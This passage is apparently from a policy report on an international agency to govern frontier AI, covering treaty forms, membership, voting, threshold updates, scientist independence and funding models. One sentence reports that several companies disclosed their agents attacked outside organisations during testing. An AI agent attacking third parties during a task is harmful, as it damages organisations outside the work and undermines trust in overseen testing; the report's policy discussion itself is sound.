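Both men's companies signed the Paris Call in November. It includes stricter requirements for developers than Amodei's September speech, such as shutdown mechanisms and stronger internal oversight, but no shared limit like the ban he proposed. Amodei has separately called for an American agency that could block releases, which would be stricter than either the Call or the proposals in his speech.

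### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their lead, and some of the evidence supports this. At the G7 in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged leaders to back an American-led effort to govern AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted governments to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on who could use the strongest models. Chip limits would slow Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are often cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's. This fits Fu's complaint about countries that use a monopoly to keep their technological edge.

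A rule can benefit a company and still be a good idea, so it helps to look at who would bear the burden of each proposal. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors far more than Anthropic, so its arguments for them deserve extra scrutiny. Mandatory tests for frontier models would mainly burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, if the threshold were high enough to exempt smaller developers. Public incident reports would also be uncomfortable for the leading companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents attacked outside organisations during testing.

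Companies could support or oppose the biological weapons ban, depending on its wording. A ban on using AI to make such weapons would require almost no change from them, because their own rules already prohibit it. A ban on releasing any model with the relevant knowledge, even behind safeguards, might force them to retrain their best products. If the ban instead allowed such models with good safeguards, closed developers could comply much more easily than open-weight ones. This would give Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial advantage, but there would also be a real safety reason for the difference.

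The companies' decisions are a better test of their sincerity than their speeches. OpenAI released Astra after the model reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, and OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough. Altman's principle about "strong evidence" would be much more demanding if someone outside the company judged the evidence. Amodei and Hassabis have both proposed national bodies that could eventually do this, which suggests they want more than favourable publicity. But Google did not sign even the voluntary Paris Call, and Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training dangerous models, arguing that its competitors might continue.

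## How should an agency be constituted?

Governments that agreed to create an agency would still have to decide on its founding document, membership conditions, voting rules, process for updating thresholds and protections for its scientists. Many of these choices involve the same trade-off between letting the agency act without powerful countries' consent and persuading those countries to join.

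### The founding act

| Founding act | Precedent | How long it took | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Over three and a half years, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957 | Countries that ratify it |
| Summit declaration | Financial Action Task Force | Nine months, from the summit of July 1989 to the first standards | Nobody, though members can press each other to comply |
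| UN General Assembly resolution | The UN's scientific panel on AI | 11 months, from the promise in September 2024 to the resolution in August 2025 | Nobody outside the UN's own staff and budget |

Only a treaty could legally oblige a government to stop its own developers. But ratification is slow, and in the United States it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some treaties never take effect even after leaders sign them. START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty meant to follow START I, never entered into force because of disagreements between the United States and Russia, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

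A treaty that demands little can be agreed much more quickly. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year after China proposed it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. The aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are general, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". A treaty that set a red line would take longer to negotiate.

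Drafters can also speed up a treaty by requiring few ratifications. The draft treaty in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. But those ratifications could come from any two countries, so Iceland and Malta could bring it into force without limiting any frontier developer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force three decades after it opened for signature.

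A UN resolution gives a body worldwide standing, but the General Assembly cannot make members obey it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that only one of the main international agreements on AI is binding, a Council of Europe convention that needs five ratifications to take effect. The convention sets out human rights principles but does not limit how capable a model may be.

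Governments could also start with a weak agreement and strengthen it. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention whose first detailed agreement, or protocol, would cover public safety. The protocol could set up a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a way to settle disputes. Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer. They signed a convention with few firm duties in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals, two years later. The method was far slower for climate change, where the convention dates from 1992 and the first binding targets took effect in 2005.

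### Membership

The founders have to decide whether to admit every country or only those that share their values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI agreements and organisations on this point, shortly before WAICO's founding. They scored how much each one emphasised certain principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

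orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the international network of AI safety institutes −1. Bodies that choose members by shared values tended to concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to everyone were more willing to emphasise sovereignty and development. This pattern may be partly circular, since "openness" raises the score. The researchers also had to score WAICO from an announcement alone. But they identify a real risk for a British-American body. If it admitted only like-minded democracies, it would exclude China and give many developing countries a reason to prefer the Shanghai-based WAICO.

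An agency that admitted everyone without conditions would have a different problem, because governments could join, vote on the rules and never apply them. Basing membership on conduct would avoid both problems. Any country could join if it adopted the red line, let testers examine its developers' models and reported serious incidents. The Antarctic Treaty works a little like this. Twelve countries signed it in 1959 and many more have joined since, but newcomers get a vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica, and seventeen have qualified. The drawbacks of a conduct test are that latecomers would have to accept rules they didn't write and poorer countries might struggle to qualify.

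Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also begin with a core group. They think membership must eventually be universal, since one country outside the agreement could endanger everyone else.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement under almost any membership rule. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but isn't a member of the UN, and China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has solved a similar problem. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States.

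### Organs and votes

International organisations usually have a plenary where every member has a vote, a smaller board that meets more often, and a secretariat of permanent staff. The IAEA's plenary elects 22 of the board's 35 members for two-year terms. The outgoing board designates the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or within their region. No country has a legal right to a permanent seat, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can expect to return every year.

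This gives the countries whose cooperation matters most a reason to stay, while the elected members keep them from deciding everything. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, but its founders would have to define "advanced". If they counted only frontier developers, the United States and China would fill most of the designated seats. If they also counted chipmaking and skill in testing, the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain would have good claims to seats.

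| Voting rule | Precedent | Who can block a decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions | No single country; China and Russia both voted against | A powerful country that loses may ignore the decision or leave |
| Weighted | At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on members' financial quotas, and the biggest decisions need 85% | The United States, which has about 16.5% | Small countries have little influence |
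| Consensus | None in operation for AI; Scher and colleagues propose it for a council of the United States and China | Any member | Deadlock |

An agency can use different voting rules for different decisions. A majority would be enough to declare that a country had violated its obligations, since requiring consensus would let the accused country's allies protect it. Members might want a stricter voting rule for granting the agency new powers, such as a right to inspect military sites.

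The Montreal Protocol offers a useful compromise for thresholds. Its members try for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agency could require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and of those without. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With six countries in that group, four would be enough.

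### Changing a threshold

Normally, countries amend a treaty by negotiating a new text, which each country then ratifies. In December 2012 governments agreed on new limits on greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, to last until the end of 2020. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the limits ran out. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, then after an eight-year delay like that one, a developer would need about 1/6,600 as much computing for the same capability.

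The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, found a way around this. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. A new convention in 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical change that governments have adopted takes effect unless more than a third of the member countries, or countries with at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, object before a deadline. Countries usually have two years to object, and must have at least one. The change takes effect six months after the deadline, but doesn't bind the countries that objected.

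This works well when most governments are merely slow, but less well when a powerful country is determined to oppose a measure. In October 2025 the IMO's members postponed a decision on a carbon price for shipping by a year, after the United States threatened sanctions against the measure's supporters. An AI agency that copied the tonnage rule but counted computing power instead of ships might also give the United States a veto, because the country probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power.

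The Montreal Protocol's "adjustment" procedure is faster and stricter. Members can tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds every member six months after the formal notice, including those that voted against it. In 1987 they planned to halve the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Adding a chemical to the list still requires an amendment and ratification. An AI treaty with this procedure could quickly lower its limit on training compute, but adding a limit on something like self-replication would take years unless the drafters had listed it from the start.

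Suppose an agency sets a training limit of 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2028, and efficiency then triples each year. On 1 January 2029 its staff propose cutting the limit to a third, about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the first three procedures, members take six months to consider the proposal and adopt it on 1 July.

| Procedure | What happens next | New limit takes effect | How many times too high it already is |
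|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Ratification takes three years | 1 July 2032 | 47 |
| Tacit acceptance, at the IMO's fastest speed for safety rules | One year for objections, then six months' wait | 1 January 2031 | 9 |
| Montreal adjustment | Six months after notice | 1 January 2030 | 3 |
| Tacit acceptance with a 30-day deadline and no separate meeting | Too few members object | 31 January 2029 | 1.1 |

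Even under the ozone procedure, the limit would therefore be three times too high on its first day. An AI limit needs a deadline measured in weeks, which gives governments little time to consult their experts. It also gives developers 30 days' warning, so some might start a large training run before the limit falls. The rules would have to specify whether a run already in progress could continue.

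An emergency power could deal with such a rush. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical staff could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Tacit acceptance would be better at keeping a stricter limit in place, because silence would count as approval.

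Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals differ widely on how often to review a threshold. Miotti and Wasil want at least one meeting a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. If efficiency triples annually, a limit becomes about 20% too high in two months. Members could also write scheduled cuts into the treaty. A 24% cut every quarter would lower the limit to about a third of its original level in a year without a vote. Members would then need the fast procedure only when progress differed from the forecast.

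### Independent scientists

If governments choose the scientists, they can choose ones whose views suit them. The UN's secretary-general proposed the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The vote gave the panel broad backing but exposed its appointments to a political fight. National science academies could nominate candidates instead, and the board could reject a name but not substitute its own. Countries without a strong academy would complain, with some justification, that the same few institutions would supply most of the panel.

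Scientists also need protection after their appointment. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints the head of the technical staff for four years, can renew the term once and can recall them at any time. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please both governments. A single longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would be safer, though members could not then remove a head for poor performance.

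Members should decide in advance how the agency will handle unwelcome findings. In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the science afterwards, but one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. A verdict on a new AI model is needed sooner, so the agency could publish each finding automatically after two weeks unless two-thirds of the board voted to delay it.

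Some of what the testers see has to stay secret, because training data may include medical or banking records as well as trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would keep a log of which staff looked at a developer's code and data. If a developer doesn't allow enough access, the staff can refuse to approve the training run. Under their draft, the staff would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments so that each can check the runs for itself. This would reassure the governments but worry a developer whose rivals are in the other country.

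The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. A ban on hiring them would leave the agency with weaker testers. The agency could instead require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep them away from a former employer's models for two years, and bar them from working for a developer for a year after they leave. Salaries would have to be high enough to make up for these restrictions. The agency would also have to choose its own testers. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if AI companies hire them and set the thresholds they use.

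### Should a citizens' assembly decide?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of both companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by cooperating but will stop cooperating if they expect others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. On this view, governments need assurance that others will slow down more than they need punishment for racing. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes.

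The argument depends on the payoffs assumed. If a government values being ahead at 12, it will race even when it is certain that its rival has stopped, so a witness would not change its decision. Trump's speech to the UN about keeping America's lead suggests that his government may see the race this way.

A global assembly would take years to organise, so Landemore proposes a quicker start in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do, and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions. National assemblies and a final global one, ideally convened by the UN, could approve or replace it. The result would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights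 did.

Meta's online discussions in 2022, which involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, are some evidence that large consultations are possible. But Landemore concedes that chatbots are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also be running a consultation about limits on themselves.

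Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in 1976 that citizens can weigh technical evidence when they have months to do it. The usual objection is that experts must decide, because a randomly chosen citizen can't tell whether a model would help someone make a virus. The city faced a similar question when it asked a board that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for splicing genes. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those that scientists had recommended, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The article credits the clear rules with attracting the city's biotechnology industry, although Harvard and MIT were presumably a large part of the attraction. A tester with 30 days to examine a model has less time to weigh the evidence than the board had.

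*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) sensibly divides the work between experts and citizens. Experts should diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Citizens should say how much risk society will accept, set the bounds of emergency powers in advance, and later judge whether officials stayed within them. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a similar division for choosing the principles that AI models follow. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would pick three sets of principles, and companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. The American institute would analyse the candidate sets but have no vote.

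Even with a limited role, a global assembly would be hard to run fairly. If it had 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese, four American and one British. Some members would live under governments that punish dissent. The US government would also be unlikely to let such a body set limits for American companies. An assembly that advised the agency and received public replies from the board, which would be required to give them, would be easier to accept.

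### The smallest workable constitution

Britain and the United States could begin with a joint declaration of about a page, which needs no ratification:

1. The members adopt one red line, on help with biological weapons, and one written method for testing it.
2. Any government may join if it adopts the line, lets qualified testers examine its developers' models, and reports its results. Taiwan may take part under a separate arrangement.
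3. Each member has one vote on a common board. Once there are more than 15 members, they elect a smaller board with some seats for the most technically advanced.
4. The technical staff may propose a new threshold at any time. It takes effect after 30 days unless more than a third of the members object. A member that objects is not bound, but must publish its reasons.
5. Scientists whom the members' science academies nominate review each verdict. They hold no shares in AI companies, and the staff publish their findings within two weeks, without dangerous details.
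6. After three years, the members decide whether to turn the declaration into a treaty.

This design leaves out the citizens' assembly because the members could convene one later without changing the rest of it. Until there was a treaty, enforcement would depend on each government's own laws.

The effect of the fourth rule would change as the group grew. With two members, one objection is half the votes, so either Britain or the United States could block a new threshold. If a third country such as Canada joined, one objection would be exactly a third of the votes, which is not enough to block, so the United States would lose its veto. The right to opt out is meant to make that acceptable to the United States. But if the United States opted out, the new threshold would no longer cover most of the leading developers, and the other members would have to decide whether to keep a stricter limit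 without them.

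## Who should pay, and how much would an agency cost?

An agency that only wrote standards and reviewed countries' laws might cost about $30 million a year. One that also tested models and kept inspectors in data centres would probably need about $500 million a year. AI companies spend so much that even the larger sum would be easy to raise, but whoever provides the money could use it to influence the agency.

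### What the two institutes cost

In June 2025 the British government set aside £240 million for its institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sum covers several years, and would last just over three and a half at the annual budget of about £66 million reported by Mint. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October but did not specify how many years it would cover. If it were spread over three years, the budget would rise to about £106 million a year.

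The American institute gets $10 million a year, though Congress's instructions for 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set that as a maximum. It also has $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer describes this second sum as a loan split across two years, and so estimates the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million. At the time, the fund's rules required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

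Press reports disagree on how the two budgets compare, mostly because they count the American money differently. £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| American budget | What it includes | British budget is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | The amount Congress provided | 8.9 |
| $11m | The institute's existing budget, according to NIST | 8.1 |
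| $15m | Congress's money and half the loan | 5.9 |

Transformer's figure of "almost six times" therefore includes the loan. The Associated Press uses $10 million and calls it about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies that the British budget is nearer $80 million.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, while NIST's 93 AI positions in 2026 cover all its AI work, not just the American institute's.

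Checking a red line on biological weapons could take most of the American institute's annual funding from Congress. The trial described earlier needs about 860 novices. If each cost $10,000 in pay, laboratory space and supervision over eight weeks, the trial would cost $8.6 million.

### The increases before Congress

The Trump administration wants to raise the American institute's budget from $11 million to $27 million in 2027, according to NIST's budget request. (*NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million.) About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, even though the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments in June.

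The request would also create 34 positions. Their salaries account for $3.7 million of the $16 million increase in the first year, because testing also needs equipment, research contracts and other support. The increase comes to about $470,000 per position, although the highest listed salary is $169,279. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts the institute needs could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

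Jay Obernolte's bill to write the institute into law would allow $20 million a year, though he thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for the larger sum and withdrew it. Transformer's sources say that a House spending rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

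Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups asked for more money in April, and OpenAI has since done the same. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. It has frozen spending at last year's levels until 11 December, and many Democrats would rather wait to settle the budget until they control both chambers in January, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

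### What existing international bodies cost

The table gives rounded core budgets from about 2024 and 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

| Body | Main work | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspecting nuclear sites and promoting peaceful uses | Over €400m | About 2,500 |
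| OPCW | Inspecting chemical sites | Just over €80m | About 500 |
| Financial Action Task Force | Reviewing countries' rules on money laundering | €10m to €20m | Several dozen |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assessing the science | About 8m Swiss francs | A dozen or so |

The two smallest bodies cost little partly because others pay for much of their work. The IPCC's authors are unpaid, and the task force borrows many of its reviewers from member governments. The two inspectorates each spend roughly €165,000 per member of staff.

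The estimate below assumes $200,000 for most staff and, for testers, the $470,000 in NIST's request.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards and reviewing countries | 60 staff | $12m |
| Scientific panel | Slightly more than the IPCC | $10m |
| Meetings, travel and translation | Rough allowance | $8m |
| **Standards body** | | **$30m** |
| Testing laboratory | 200 staff | $94m |
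| Permanent inspectors at the 100 largest data centres | 10 per site | $200m |
| Visits to 400 smaller data centres | 240 inspectors | $48m |
| Cameras, seals and traffic recorders | $100,000 per site | $50m |
| Chip register, investigations and management | 300 staff | $60m |
| **Inspectorate, including the standards body** | | **$482m** |

Keeping two inspectors at a site day and night takes about ten people, allowing for weekends and leave. Two inspectors would visit each of the smaller sites for three days every month, and each inspector would spend 120 days a year in the field.

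The number of sites affects the cost most. If 300 data centres needed permanent inspectors instead of 100, the agency would need another 2,000 people and over $400 million more. If secure chip meters existed, monthly visits might be enough everywhere. That would save nearly $190 million a year, so governments have a financial reason to fund research on meters before they sign a treaty.

### Government contributions

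Most international organisations charge their members according to a fixed scale. The United Nations bases its scale mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer countries and a maximum of 22% of the budget. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum, China 20.004% and Britain 3.991%.

If an AI agency with a budget of $500 million used the same scale, the United States would owe $110 million, China $100 million and Britain $20 million. The poorest countries would owe $5,000 each. Britain would owe less than a quarter of what it spends on its own institute, while the United States would owe at least seven times what it spends on its own.

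The other countries could fund the agency without the United States. If they split the cost in the same proportions, China's bill would rise to $128 million and Britain's to about $26 million. But China would then be by far the largest payer, which could make the American government even less willing to join.

### A levy on computing

A levy would charge companies in proportion to what they invest in computing. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, said in the House of Lords that the leading companies are spending about £500 billion on AI this year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

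To raise $500 million from the four companies, the levy would have to be 500 ÷ 740,000, or about 0.07%.

| Company | Planned investment in 2026 | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $149m |
| Alphabet | $205bn | $139m |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $115m |
| Meta | $145bn | $98m |

Seven cents on every $100 is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data centre. The calculation is crude, because some of this investment has nothing to do with AI, and the list leaves out Chinese companies. Developers that rent computing power would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. If investment halved, the agency would lose half its income unless members doubled the rate.

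An AI agency could charge large buyers of advanced chips, much as the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills charge companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the companies pay the funds directly. Sales records collected for the chip levy would help the agency keep its chip register up to date, but the levy would give buyers another reason to hide purchases.

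### Fees and gifts

Developers could instead pay a fee for each test. If the laboratory tested 40 frontier models a year, it would have to charge about $2.4 million per model to cover its $94 million budget. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged drug companies about $4.7 million for a full application in fiscal 2026, so a fee of this size is plausible. But fees would not suit the agency's other work, such as searching for secret data centres, which nobody would pay it to do. A small open-weight developer might also have no income to pay a fee.

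Voluntary contributions can start immediately because they need neither a treaty nor a tax. They are useful for setting up a scientific panel or helping poorer countries train testers, but they are a bad way to pay permanent inspectors, whose jobs would depend on donors renewing them each year.

### When a large payer withholds its share

In the 1990s the US Congress held back part of what the United States owed the United Nations, partly to force changes in how the organisation worked. By the end of the decade the United States was the UN's largest debtor, owing over $1 billion, close to the level at which a country loses its vote in the General Assembly. Congress then offered to pay $926 million on conditions that included a smaller American share of the budget. In December 2000 the other members agreed to lower the maximum share for any member, which the United States paid, from 25% to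 22%. The media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year.

In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, as American law required after the agency admitted Palestine as a member. UNESCO lost 22% of its budget and had to cut programmes. The United States could likewise stop paying an AI agency that found an American model over a red line or agreed to inspect a military site. A loss of $110 million would equal the cost of 550 inspectors.

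The agency could keep a reserve of half a year's budget, $250 million, which would cover that gap for more than two years. Members could also suspend a debtor's vote after one year of arrears, instead of the UN's two, and lower the maximum share any country pays. A 15% maximum would limit what one country could withhold to $75 million a year, but the others would have to pay more from the start.

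Voluntary contributions are easier to withdraw, although a small agency can survive losing some of them. The United States stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, and other governments were able to raise their contributions because the panel needed only a few million dollars. Charging developers fees gives them a different kind of leverage, because if testing is voluntary, a company can refuse both to pay and to be tested.

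Under the levy, no government has to approve a payment each year, but Congress could still cut off the agency's funding. All four companies in the example are American, so if Congress told them not to pay, the agency would lose its entire budget, rather than the 22% it would lose under the UN scale. To make the agency less dependent on the US than it would be under that scale, members would need to charge chip buyers in every participating country, including China.

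### When companies pay their examiner

An examiner that needs a company's money may hesitate to fail that company's product. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they keep getting work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

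Companies can also influence the conditions attached to their fees. In 1992, drug companies agreed to pay the FDA in return for deadlines on its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. If AI developers paid for tests on condition that testers finished within 30 days, the deadline could similarly lead testers to skip the slow laboratory trials that matter most for biological risks.

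Gifts in kind create a similar dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million from the government. That seems reasonable for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, but it would be riskier for an agency that judged those companies' models.

Independent experts would hold a majority on the board of Hassabis's industry-funded testing body, according to TechCentral, but it is unclear who would choose them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments look busy.

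California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published stricter proposals from a panel of experts in November 2026. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence. The panel also asked California to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one. A surcharge on audit fees would support a public computing service.

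An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that assigning auditors makes their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI tests are harder to recheck than emissions, but a second team could rerun a sample of them.

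For these reasons, a levy is a better way to pay for testing than fees. A formula would set what each company owed, regardless of what the testers found, and companies would have no say in who tested their models. Governments could pay for the rest of the agency according to the UN scale, since only they can give inspectors the right to enter a site. On the estimates above, the levy would raise $94 million and governments would contribute $388 million, including $85 million from the United States.

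If the United States withheld its share and stopped its companies from paying the levy, the agency could lose $179 million a year, or 37% of its budget. A $250 million reserve would cover that loss for about 17 months, much less than a presidential term.
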